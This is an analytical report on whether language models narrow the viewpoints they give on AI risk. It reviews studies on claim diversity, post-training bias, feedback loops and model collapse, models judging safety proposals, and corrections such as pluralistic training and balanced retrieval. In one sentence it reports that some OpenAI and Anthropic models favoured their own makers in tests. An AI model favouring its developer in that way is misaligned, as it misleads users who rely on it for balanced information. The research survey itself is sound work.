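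The table gives the Hill–Shannon diversity of the claims about a typical topic. The figures for the typical model come from a statistical model that Wright and colleagues fitted to all their results.

| Source of the claims | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Typical model, from memory | 940 |
| Typical model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 Google results | 3,110 |

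The web pages were about 19 percent more varied than GPT-5's answers. This figure is a minimum, because the sample of pages captured less of their full range than the samples of the models' answers did. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones of the same generation. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so produce a narrower set of statements.

This is real evidence against a simple decline, but it is compatible with the sameness Kim and colleagues found. Wright and colleagues measured the range of one model's claims over many requests, while Kim and colleagues compared different models' answers to one question. Five models could each make the same 2,600 claims about a topic, even if that was more than any of their predecessors made. A model could also add hundreds of facts about a subject without adding a single argument. Newer models' estimates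 on extinction have moved closer together, whatever has happened to the range of their claims.

The gains from retrieval were also uneven. They were largest for topics from the United States and a few other large countries, probably because the searches ran from the United States and found more varied pages about those topics. Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and the local-language articles more for none.

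### Which solutions does post-training favour?

A falling diversity score doesn't show which viewpoints have disappeared. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tracked individual topics in eight families of models before and after post-training. They asked each model for a one-sentence solution to the climate crisis, 50 times with each of 64 wordings, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

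Post-training increased mentions of renewable energy. The odds of a mention were about 45 times higher for the larger models than for the smaller models without post-training. If the topic had appeared in 10 percent of answers before, that increase would put it in about 83 percent. Social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power became less common. A one-sentence answer has to leave most topics out, but the models without post-training mentioned a wider range under the same limit.

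Peter and colleagues see a bias towards technical fixes, which fits the climate results fairly well but their smaller test on poverty and homelessness less well. In that test, post-training made retraining for workers more common, but also universal basic income, which is not really a technical fix, while landlord reform and pension reform became rarer. Models also differ in what they leave out. Four newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the others did.

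### Which arguments about AI risk are most exposed?

Nobody has repeated these studies with AI risk as the topic, so what follows is inference. If the pattern holds there, models will keep the arguments that many people make and lose those that are local, held by a minority or unusually specific.

A nurses' union might make a local argument, for example that nurses take the blame when the system their hospital bought to rank emergency patients gets the ranking wrong. A model would probably turn this into a general remark about accountability. If the union had published its objection only in Portuguese, the model might omit it entirely. One minority argument is that AI is much like earlier technologies and that existing regulators need better staff more than new laws. It resembles the argument about Silicon Valley's lobbying that every model missed.

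Specific arguments can disappear from any side of the debate, including the side that models seem to favour. Koçak and colleagues found dozens of mechanisms in pessimistic podcast interviews. Models would probably repeat the most common, a misaligned superintelligence, and drop many that only one guest described. A reader would then learn that some experts fear losing control of AI, but not the specific chain of events that one of them has in mind, which is the part a critic could check.

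These studies offer less evidence about prominent institutions. Kim and colleagues counted how many writers made an argument, not how famous the writers were. An idea from a famous institute might still disappear if few others shared it, while a common idea might survive even if all its proponents were unknown bloggers. Fame would help an idea survive only if it led other people to repeat it, as it often does.

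The climate results suggest that post-training may also make models recommend safety tests and alignment research more often, and changes in who owns or controls AI less often. The mixed results on poverty are a reason not to put much weight on this. Someone could easily check by giving the same models Peter and colleagues' prompts with "the dangers of AI" in place of the climate crisis.

### Can a community agree too soon?

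Losing a viewpoint does harm only if the viewpoint was worth having. A community may reject a good idea after a run of bad luck, which is one reason to keep unpopular ideas alive. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They know exactly how well the old treatment works, so they can learn only from trials of the new one. At the start, they put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that seems better, so only the last two try the new one.

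Suppose that the new treatment really is better, but that both trials happen to go badly. Each researcher thinks that such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each bad result therefore multiplies the odds in the new treatment's favour by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If all four researchers see both results, the most optimistic one's odds change as follows:

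0.66/0.34 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.86

This is a probability of about 0.46. Everyone is now below one half, so nobody tries the new treatment again or discovers the mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

In Zollman's computer simulations, groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed faster but were more likely to settle on the worse option. Chatbots that all give the same summary could have a similar effect on a field, because they show everyone the same evidence and the same verdict on it.

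Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that this result depends on the problem being hard. Zollman had given the better option a success rate of 0.501, against 0.5 for the other. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised it to 0.51, sharing less information improved a six-person group's chance of success by only about 2 percentage points, and at 0.53 the benefit disappeared. They conclude that telling scientists to communicate less is bad advice. But they accept the more general point in Zollman's later work that a community does better if its members hold a variety of opinions for a while before they agree.

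Real examples of harm from too much shared information are also scarce. Philosophers often cite stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on acid until the 1980s, when researchers found that a bacterium was the main cause. In the usual account, scientists had given up on a bacterial cause after a large study in 1954 looked for bacteria in the stomach and found none. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined papers from the decade before that study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the idea. They doubt that other examples will be easy to find.

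AI risk has some of the features that cause Zollman's problem. Evidence about the most extreme dangers is thin, and researchers may struggle to tell which of two approaches is better. But the problem also requires that evidence stop arriving once people lose interest. That is plausible for a method of controlling advanced AI, since nobody learns whether it works unless somebody tries it. It is much less plausible for a discriminatory hiring tool, which keeps rejecting applicants even if no researcher is studying it, and some of those applicants will complain or sue. Premature agreement is therefore a greater danger for neglected research ideas than for harms people can already see.

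### When is a narrower answer a better one?

Many claims should disappear. Suppose an older model sometimes wrote that AI can't solve hard mathematical problems, and a newer one never does. The newer model's answers are less varied but more accurate. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that measures to preserve variety can do harm when they delay agreement on a theory that works.

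In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) give the best evidence that models' answers can improve as they become more alike. They asked a small Llama 2 model 434 controversial questions before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model usually answered yes or no, and its position often changed between attempts. Most answers afterward presented both sides, so they resembled one another more, but each contained more views. Earlier answers that included something the later ones lacked were usually poor.

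However, GPT-4 judged which answers were poor. Since automated evaluators tend to rate common arguments higher, it may have marked down some answers for being unusual. Presenting both sides also doesn't guarantee a wide range of views. All five models did so in the debate about Silicon Valley but left out several of the human writers' arguments.

### Which differences matter?

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity has no meaning until people specify which differences matter to them in a particular setting. In this approach, they choose features, score each answer from 0 to 1 on each feature, and measure how the scores are spread. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about 200 times for a love story about a nurse. Names and settings could vary, but the stories were nearly uniform on the chosen features, with a man and a woman as the couple in about 99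 percent of them.

Rios-Sialer also notes that some uniformity is desirable. For example, every answer should score zero for toxic language. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) sorts requests into eight types, some of which should get much the same answer every time.

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions about the dangers of AI, in different words each time. Every answer names loss of control as the main danger. Half recommend technical research, a quarter recommend a treaty and a quarter recommend licences for developers. The Hill–Shannon diversity of the remedies is

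exp(0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 0.25 ln 4) ≈ 2.8

The figure is 1 for the dangers and 100 for the wording. A critic who thinks models ignore discrimination would look at the dangers and call the answers narrow. A policymaker who has already decided to work on loss of control would look at the remedies and find a reasonable selection. Rios-Sialer leaves the choice of features to users and affected communities, so the method makes this disagreement explicit but cannot settle it.

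A high score can also come from invented variety. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model can produce many different answers without covering the views that people actually hold. When Kim and colleagues asked Gemini for variety, its arguments were more often unique than the human writers' were, but it missed 45 percent of the writers' arguments. Across the five models, roughly half of the arguments in these varied sets matched none of the human writers' arguments. Some may be good ideas that a panel of five people didn't think of, but they don't replace the missing arguments.

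A sensible test for an argument about AI risk is whether it would change a reader's estimate of the danger, priorities or choice of policy, and whether anyone has refuted it. Unlike another statement that AI has both benefits and risks, the nurses' objection would pass, because it identifies a harm that the hospital could prevent by changing who is responsible for the ranking.

Even then, there is the question of how much space a model should give a view that few people hold. Suppose that 95 percent of AI researchers prefer one explanation of a danger and 5 percent prefer another. If a model's answers matched these shares, only one in 20 would give the minority explanation, and most readers would never see it. Giving both explanations every time would show everyone the minority explanation, but might make it look more popular than it is. Wu and Bodhwani treat matching the shares and including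 both explanations as separate goals that need separate tests, and add that a one-sided set of answers can be right when people actually agree.

The result also depends on whose views the model is supposed to represent. Machine-learning researchers, the general public and job applicants rejected by an automated system would probably list different dangers of AI. Wu and Bodhwani searched for studies that test whether models cover the range of views within a particular country or social group, where local and minority arguments would show up. As of October 2026, they had found none that met their criteria.

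## Do models' outputs feed back into their sources?

If later models learn from current models' answers, viewpoints missing from those answers will be harder to recover. When a model cites a source or repeats its claims, that source would become more prominent in the text that later models search or train on, and those models would then be more likely to cite or repeat it again.

Feedback could happen at different speeds, depending on the route. An AI-written page can appear in search results within days, but a new model may take months to train, and a citation in a journal may take years to influence other authors.

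### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose that nine institutes write about AI risk. One supplies 20 percent of the text and the other eight supply 10 percent each. Let s be the first institute's share of the text in one round, and f(s) its share of what models write after learning from that text. If a fraction h of the next round's text is new human writing, in which the institute still has 20 percent, then

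next s = 0.2h + (1 − h) f(s)

If models repeated each institute in proportion to its share, f(s) would equal s. The institute would then stay at 20 percent on average, however much of the text was AI-written.

Now suppose that models exaggerate differences, so that an institute with twice as much text as another gets four times as much space in their answers, and one with three times as much gets nine times. Then

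f(s) = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²/8)

| Round | No new human writing | Half human | Three quarters human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 1 | 33 | 27 | 23 |
| 2 | 67 | 36 | 26 |
| 3 | 97 | 46 | 27 |
| Long run | 100 | 57 | 30 |

New human writing keeps the institute from taking over completely, but the institute's share still ends up well above 20 percent. The squaring rule is only an illustration, and nobody has measured f for writing on AI risk. The example also assumes that human authors are independent of the models. If they ask a chatbot what to read before they write, the institute's share of human writing will rise too.

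### AI-written pages in search results

Search assistants already draw on AI-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four assistants cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers were able to extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a detection program, classified about 16 percent of these as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3 percent for ChatGPT to 27.8 percent for Copilot.

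The true figure may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts or on 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models. But it did not flag 31 percent of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If all 105 articles were AI-written and Pangram missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, about 23 percent of the cited pages would be AI-generated.

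Most of these pages came from little-known websites. The 25 most-cited sites received 24 percent of all citations but supplied only 3 percent of the AI-generated pages. We would expect the opposite if AI-written text strengthened the most prominent publishers. Such text could still strengthen those publishers' ideas, since an obscure site's AI-written article about extinction might repeat the same 10 percent figure that most models already give.

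The citations include 28 AI-generated pages from factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool". An assistant that cites one of those pages is relying on another AI system's account of the evidence.

Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't measure how much of the web's writing on these subjects is AI-generated, so we can't tell whether the assistants cite such pages more or less often than their share of the web would predict. They also didn't check whether a page became more prominent after an assistant cited it. Their audit therefore supports only the first part of the loop. The proportion of cited pages that are AI-generated could also be quite different for AI risk.

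### Citations in AI-assisted papers

Citations in published papers are a more direct route. When Liu and colleagues had models rewrite sentences from language-technology papers, the models cited more famous work and criticised less than the human authors had. These differences may be connected, because criticism is one way for newer and less famous work to get cited. The papers that human authors disagreed with or tried to improve on were the most recent and averaged 322 citations, compared with 583 for those they cited in support and 670 for those they mentioned as background. Even when models did write critical sentences, they cited work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human authors' choices.

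Giving GPT-5.1 live web search hardly changed how critical its citations were, so the problem isn't just that models don't know about recent papers.

However, nobody published the models' sentences, and Liu and colleagues did not examine papers that people had written with AI help. Authors can reject a model's suggestions, so the effect on the literature depends on how many they accept. If one citation in ten came from a model that favoured famous papers as strongly as GPT-4o did in the test by Algaba and colleagues, the most-cited 1 percent of papers would increase their share of all citations by only about 3 percentage points. That increase could grow if later authors copied the references.

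### Training on model output

Researchers have studied the training route most closely. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that indiscriminate training on model-generated text causes model collapse, in which rare events in the original data disappear and the model's behaviour narrows.

Chance alone can make rare claims disappear, even if models have no preference for common ones. Suppose each new training collection is the same size as the last and is made up of passages drawn from it at random, with repeats allowed. A claim that appears once has a 37 percent chance of missing the next collection, and if it does, no later model can learn it. After ten rounds, 84 percent of the claims that started with one copy are gone, compared with 18 percent of those that started with ten and almost none of those that started with a hundred. Suresh, Thangaraj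 and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed mathematically that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text. The local and minority arguments that models already tend to omit would also disappear first.

This calculation assumes that each collection replaces the previous one, but developers can keep old human writing and add to it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes keeping some human-generated data as a simple way to limit the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise proposes accumulating real and synthetic data.

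Researchers disagree about how much human data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that models trained only on synthetic data inevitably collapse, but cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data keeps them stable. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a small, fixed proportion isn't enough and that models need more real data than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* reports a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that mixing in synthetic data has harmed image generators in some settings and helped them in others.

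Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as collapse. A model can stop improving without losing any claims, or lose rare claims while its average performance looks fine.

Keeping the old text also solves only part of the problem. It prevents claims from vanishing by chance, but their share of the text can still shrink if models consistently overrepresent other claims. In the example of the nine institutes, suppose developers keep everything and each round add a batch of AI-written text as large as the original collection. No original passage disappears, but after five rounds only a sixth of the collection is human writing, and the first institute's share has risen from 20 to 58 percent.

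### Would a variety of models help?

Models might correct one another's errors if they differed enough. Hodel and West tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a set of Wikipedia articles equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share, then wrote continuations of passages from it. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output, divided it among the copies for the next round of training, and repeated this ten times.

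They scored the models by their perplexity on human-written articles that the models had not been trained on. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A single model did best at first, since it was trained on all the data, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. A group of four did best on average over the ten rounds. With a larger model, the single copy deteriorated even more and the best group size rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original articles in each round helped the single model most, but hardly changed which group size was best.

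Perplexity reflects some loss of variety, because a model that has lost information about unusual passages will predict them badly. But it can't show whether an argument has disappeared, and an encyclopedia contains few arguments.

The models in the experiment also differed because each was trained on different articles. Commercial developers train their models on much the same web text, so hundreds of products could behave more like the experiment's small groups than its large ones.

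### Evidence that only resembles a loop

The recursive citation experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues looks like a loop, but being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again.

A trend towards concentration can be misleading too. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.2 million computer science papers. The Gini coefficient of the papers' main keywords, a measure of how unevenly they were distributed, rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. The coefficient for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

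The narrowing started in 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. ChatGPT appeared five years later, and if the data had begun then, the narrowing might have looked like an effect of AI-written text. After 2017, scientists moved into AI in large numbers, and 54 percent of the subfield changes that Lu and colleagues recorded ended there. Writing on AI risk could narrow in the same way if many people took up one promising idea, regardless of what chatbots recommended.

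Lu and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop among human reviewers. Five of their 100 simulated scientists wrote far more papers than the rest, and in some versions, scientists who submitted more papers also reviewed more. Reviewers preferred work close to their own interests, and having a paper accepted reinforced its author's interests. Accepted topics narrowed faster when reviewing depended more strongly on submissions. The simulation is simple and contains no language models, but a language model that reviewed a large share of a field's papers would resemble an extremely prolific reviewer.

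### When models judge safety research

AI safety is unusual because the systems it studies can help with the research. If models help people write, review and choose safety research, later models will learn about AI risk partly from the resulting papers.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge such research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had confidently scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. The other 18 models agreed 41 to 59 percent of the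 time, and none was clearly better than guessing.

Human judgement was not very reliable either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong forum estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models seemed to have had no web search.

Models would narrow the field only if they shared a consistent preference, and there are some signs that they do. Poor judgement alone would not be enough, since a model that chose proposals at random would waste money but still fund a wide range of work. Baig and colleagues asked five models to judge which proposal in each pair was more novel. Human researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel (correlations between 0.36 and 0.51), but the models' own preferences had little relation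 to their novelty ratings (correlations between −0.22 and 0.12). The models could apparently recognise new ideas but gave novelty little or no weight when choosing between proposals.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models choose what to do next in a research project. When the models departed from the human authors' plans, they shared some preferences and often favoured scaling up or generalising the work.

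*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. It compares more than 90,000 proposals that six models based on the literature up to 2025 with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models could cite as wide a range of work as the researchers did, but they rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers thought least of the proposals whose ideas matched no human paper, so the models were probably not finding good directions that researchers had missed.

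Training models to agree with experts could create a different problem. All ten researchers in *TASTE* came from two organisations in the AI safety community, so a model that learned to match them would learn that community's taste. At one stage in producing their proposals, Baig and colleagues used a model to rank drafts by their similarity to real proposals from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. This was a sensible way to make realistic test material, but a funder that chose projects the same way would mostly get more of what those organisations already do.

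Models' ideas have at least reached a real selection process. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship programme, without telling the selectors. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them.

None of these studies shows that models' preferences have changed what safety researchers work on. A funder could test this by showing a model's rankings to half of its selection panels, chosen at random, and comparing the projects the two groups picked. To show a feedback loop, researchers would then have to wait for the projects to be published and see whether later models recommended more work like them.

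## Which corrections work?

If AI systems give too narrow an account of AI risk, developers could change the text they gather, the way they train models or the documents their systems retrieve. Users could write different prompts or rely less on any one answer. Most of the evidence about these corrections comes from other contested subjects.

### Adding neglected text

Developers could choose which sites to crawl by sampling the quality of their pages, as Ostendorff proposes, or give neglected writing more weight in training. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues added changed models' choices considerably, but they totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, more than 20 times the estimated size of the LessWrong forum. A nurses' union's one-page objection to a hospital's software would have no such effect, even if a developer deliberately included it.

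Later steps can't make up for missing text, however. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a system can change the weight of the views it already has but can't recover one that is absent. Similarly, people who rate answers during post-training can't choose an opinion that none of the answers expresses. Most of the work of adding missing text is finding out what is missing, which requires people who know the debates well. No one appears to have published a test of whether adding neglected writing broadens models' answers about AI risk.

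### Training for several viewpoints

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish two goals that a developer could train a model to meet. Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of views acceptable in public debate, means covering every reasonable view in each answer. Distributional pluralism means matching how common each view is. A third goal, steerable pluralism, means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user names, such as a trade unionist's.

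Developers can pursue these goals by training on the full range of survey answers instead of only the majority's, or by learning a separate measure of each group's preferences. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes several answers to a question and training strengthens those that score above the average for that set. With this method, even fairly small models learned to present several viewpoints in one answer.

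The score has to reward validity as well as coverage. Suppose people hold five reasonable views on a question and a model's answer contains six, three of which match. Its coverage, the share of the five views that it includes, is 3/5, or 60 percent. Its validity, the share of its own views that people hold, is 3/6, or 50 percent. A developer who rewarded only coverage would encourage the model to pad its answers with views nobody holds. Models are also poor judges of the variety in their own answers. In tests for *PERSPECTRA* (2026), leading models overestimated how many distinct viewpoints a set of arguments contained.

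Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people how well models represented their views. Each of 1,208 Americans wrote their view on three of 60 questions and voted on statements by other participants. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike, and counted an answer as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's members rated that answer at least 4 on average.

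The models covered 39 percent of viewpoints on average. Covering one viewpoint per question would have scored 16.9 percent, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints, of which the models covered two or three. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

This score counts a rare view as much as a common one. One objection is that this creates false balance, since treating every view equally can make a weak or unpopular one look stronger than it is. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that weights each view by the number of people who hold it. On gun control, they found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the largest (held by 61 percent of participants) and another held by 5 percent, would score 33 percent on the unweighted measure and 66 percent on the weighted one.

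The models averaged 48 percent on the weighted measure. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 52 percent, higher than seven of the eight models. The researchers suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, which would make an average of 4 harder to reach. Even so, leaving out fringe views doesn't fully explain the low scores.

### What do developers ask of their models?

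Developers also publish rules about contested questions. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a model that answers politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, "without promoting any particular agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the rules also barred models from steering users by emphasising some key perspectives and omitting others. On climate policy, for example, a model should give both economic and environmental arguments.

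OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganised the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic likewise asked for balanced information on political questions and discouraged unsolicited opinions.

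Rules against taking sides don't necessarily produce broad answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with other researchers' ratings of political slant, for seven models and 15 questions. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to be rated as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a bland answer from the political centre can look neutral because it leaves out minority views. Companies' rules are also weak evidence of how their models behave, since some OpenAI and Anthropic models have favoured their own makers in tests.

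Someone still has to decide which perspectives are "key". OpenAI has written that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and it collects views through feedback forms, experts and listening sessions. But the company chooses whom to ask and what to do with their answers. The voting method that Poole-Dayan and colleagues used partly solves this problem, because the viewpoints came from the participants. But the researchers still chose the questions, and a sample of English-speaking Americans can't show what people elsewhere think about AI. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that anyone who says a model is pluralistic should state whose views they used as the standard, which would at least let critics challenge that choice.

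### Retrieving the other side

Retrieval is easier to change than training, because the model can stay as it is. A common method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), trades a document's relevance against its similarity to documents already chosen. At each step, the system picks the document d with the highest value of

λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, s)

where q is the question and Sim measures similarity in content. The maximum is taken over the documents s that the system has already chosen. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance matters.

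Suppose someone asks whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and the system can use only two documents. It chooses the most relevant one first, then calculates the scores of the other two with λ set to 0.5:

| Document | Relevance | Similarity to first report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory report | 0.90 | – | Already chosen |
| Second laboratory report | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
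| Dissenting paper | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

A system that used relevance alone would choose both laboratory reports. MMR replaces the second with the dissenting paper, as it would for any λ below about 0.79.

However, two documents can have similar content and opposite conclusions. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that opponents often use the same vocabulary, so MMR may penalise retrieving both. If the dissenting paper answered the first report point by point, its similarity to that report might be 0.97. Its score would then be about −0.14, and MMR would select the second laboratory report instead.

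MMR can also promote weak sources for variety, because its formula doesn't measure quality. A rambling web page with a relevance of 0.50 and a similarity of 0.10 would score 0.20 and rank above the dissenting paper in the table. Developers could remove poor documents before applying MMR, but a filter that judged quality by reputation or style might also remove the outsider sources MMR was supposed to find.

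### Do opposing documents change the answer?

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct method. A small classifier labels each document as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system retrieves two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. The researchers used 210 questions with no accepted answer and added accurate but one-sided documents to the collection until these made up about 19 percent of the argumentative documents on a typical topic. Each answer scored +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, so an average near 0 means the answers favoured neither side overall.

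| How the system chose five documents | Average after adding supporting documents | Average after adding opposing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Most relevant, plus an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| At random from the top 20 | +0.33 | −0.23 |
| MMR | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Fixed quotas | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Fixed quotas, plus the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

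The instruction did little by itself, presumably because a model can't use evidence it hasn't been given. Quotas worked much better, although their advantage over MMR was clear only when the added documents opposed the proposition. The full method also brought the averages close to zero for four models from other developers. On a graphics processor, classifying 20 documents took about 1.5 percent as long as writing an answer. On an ordinary processor, it took 16 percent as long. When the researchers added no one-sided documents, the method raised ratings of how many arguments the answers covered from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, with little change in accuracy.

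An average near zero doesn't mean that each answer was balanced, since strong answers in opposite directions cancel out. The quotas also work only for questions with two sides. Documents can't be sorted into supporting and opposing for a question like "What are the main dangers of AI?", because answers such as loss of control, discrimination and concentrated power aren't opposites. A developer could set a quota for each framing, but would then have to decide which framings to include.

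False balance is a bigger problem for quotas than for a benchmark. If the evidence strongly favours one answer, two documents on each side will make the question look evenly split. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing only questions without an accepted answer, but a working system would have to recognise such questions itself.

Agrawal and colleagues, who work at Amazon, propose representing opinions in proportion to how common they are. They had language models label the opinions in seller forums and hotel reviews before a retrieval system searched them. This brought the mix of sentiments in the retrieved documents 18 to 48 percent closer to the mix in the whole collection. Human judges preferred the resulting answers in 79 percent of 48 comparisons on the forum questions, though the judges were the researchers' colleagues.

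Proportional retrieval would answer the false-balance objection, but on AI risk it could preserve the concentration it was meant to correct. If a hundred pages repeat one institute's estimate, the system will treat the estimate as a hundred times as common as a critic's argument that appears once. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a collection may be a biased sample of what people think. Counting all the pages that repeat the same original source as one would help. The system could then include a minority view where the evidence is unsettled and state how much support that view has.

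Even varied documents may have little effect on the variety of answers. In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) asked four models the same open-ended questions ten times each. Adding MMR to an ordinary retrieval system hardly made the answers more varied, and they were less varied than answers written without retrieval. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval did increase variety, but they worded their requests in many different ways, which would bring up different passages.

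Their own system, DIVERGE, looks for a viewpoint missing from its earlier answers, searches for evidence about it and writes a new answer. This roughly doubled variety compared with asking a model repeatedly without retrieval, and reduced quality, as judged by a language model, by less than 2 percent on average. Each new viewpoint requires another round of searching and writing, and a user who reads only one of the ten answers won't see most of the variety.

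### Simulated stakeholders

Asking a single model for more variety produces more arguments but still misses many that people make. Hu and colleagues also found that such prompts often reduced quality. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) instead had a language model play many people with different interests in a companion chatbot.

The system starts with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, users and regulators. The model plays each role and lists others who affect the chatbot or are affected by it, then repeats this with the new roles until it finds no more. The system links roles that listed each other into a "small-world" network, which has tight clusters and a few connections between them. It then removes weak links and loops, so that ideas travel in one direction. Each role proposes risks after seeing those proposed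 by the roles that link to it.

Finally, the system ranks the risks by their proposers' positions in the network. One ranking favours roles with many links. Another uses betweenness centrality, which is high for roles that lie on many of the shortest paths between other roles. A parent who connects family life with schools and technology, for example, would score high.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had proposed in eight workshops, without a starting list. Five experts rated these risks. The researchers matched the systems' risks to the practitioners' and gave them the ratings of the risks they matched. With the betweenness ranking, the network's risks averaged 3.48 out of 5 for novelty, about 1.1 points above a single model's and 0.5 above those of simulated stakeholders without a network. Plausibility and severity did not fall. When the researchers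 instead ranked risks by how many links their proposers had, the network's novelty score was only 3.18, so the choice of ranking accounted for more than half of its lead over the unconnected stakeholders.

The novelty scores counted only risks that matched one of the practitioners' risks, so a risk that no practitioner had thought of couldn't raise a system's score. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks, or 44 percent, matched anything the systems produced. The highest-scoring example, from the simulated parent, was unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, a danger researchers had already written about. The experts rated novelty on a three-point scale, which Zhou and colleagues converted to five points, so the gain of 1.1 is little more than half a point on the original scale.

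In a second test, 40 young people, mostly frequent chatbot users from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams started with a list of risks from the practitioners, and six with an equally long list from the network. Each team traced the consequences of the chatbot, then the consequences of those consequences, and so on.

| Risks per team | Practitioners' list | Network's list |
|---|---|---|
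| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second level | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third level | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the network's list found more than twice as many social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 per team against 2.4), but slightly fewer risks to privacy and security. This result is encouraging, but there were few teams and the researchers didn't rate the quality of the new risks. No team started from a single model's list, so the trial can't show whether the network helped or any AI-written list would have done as well.

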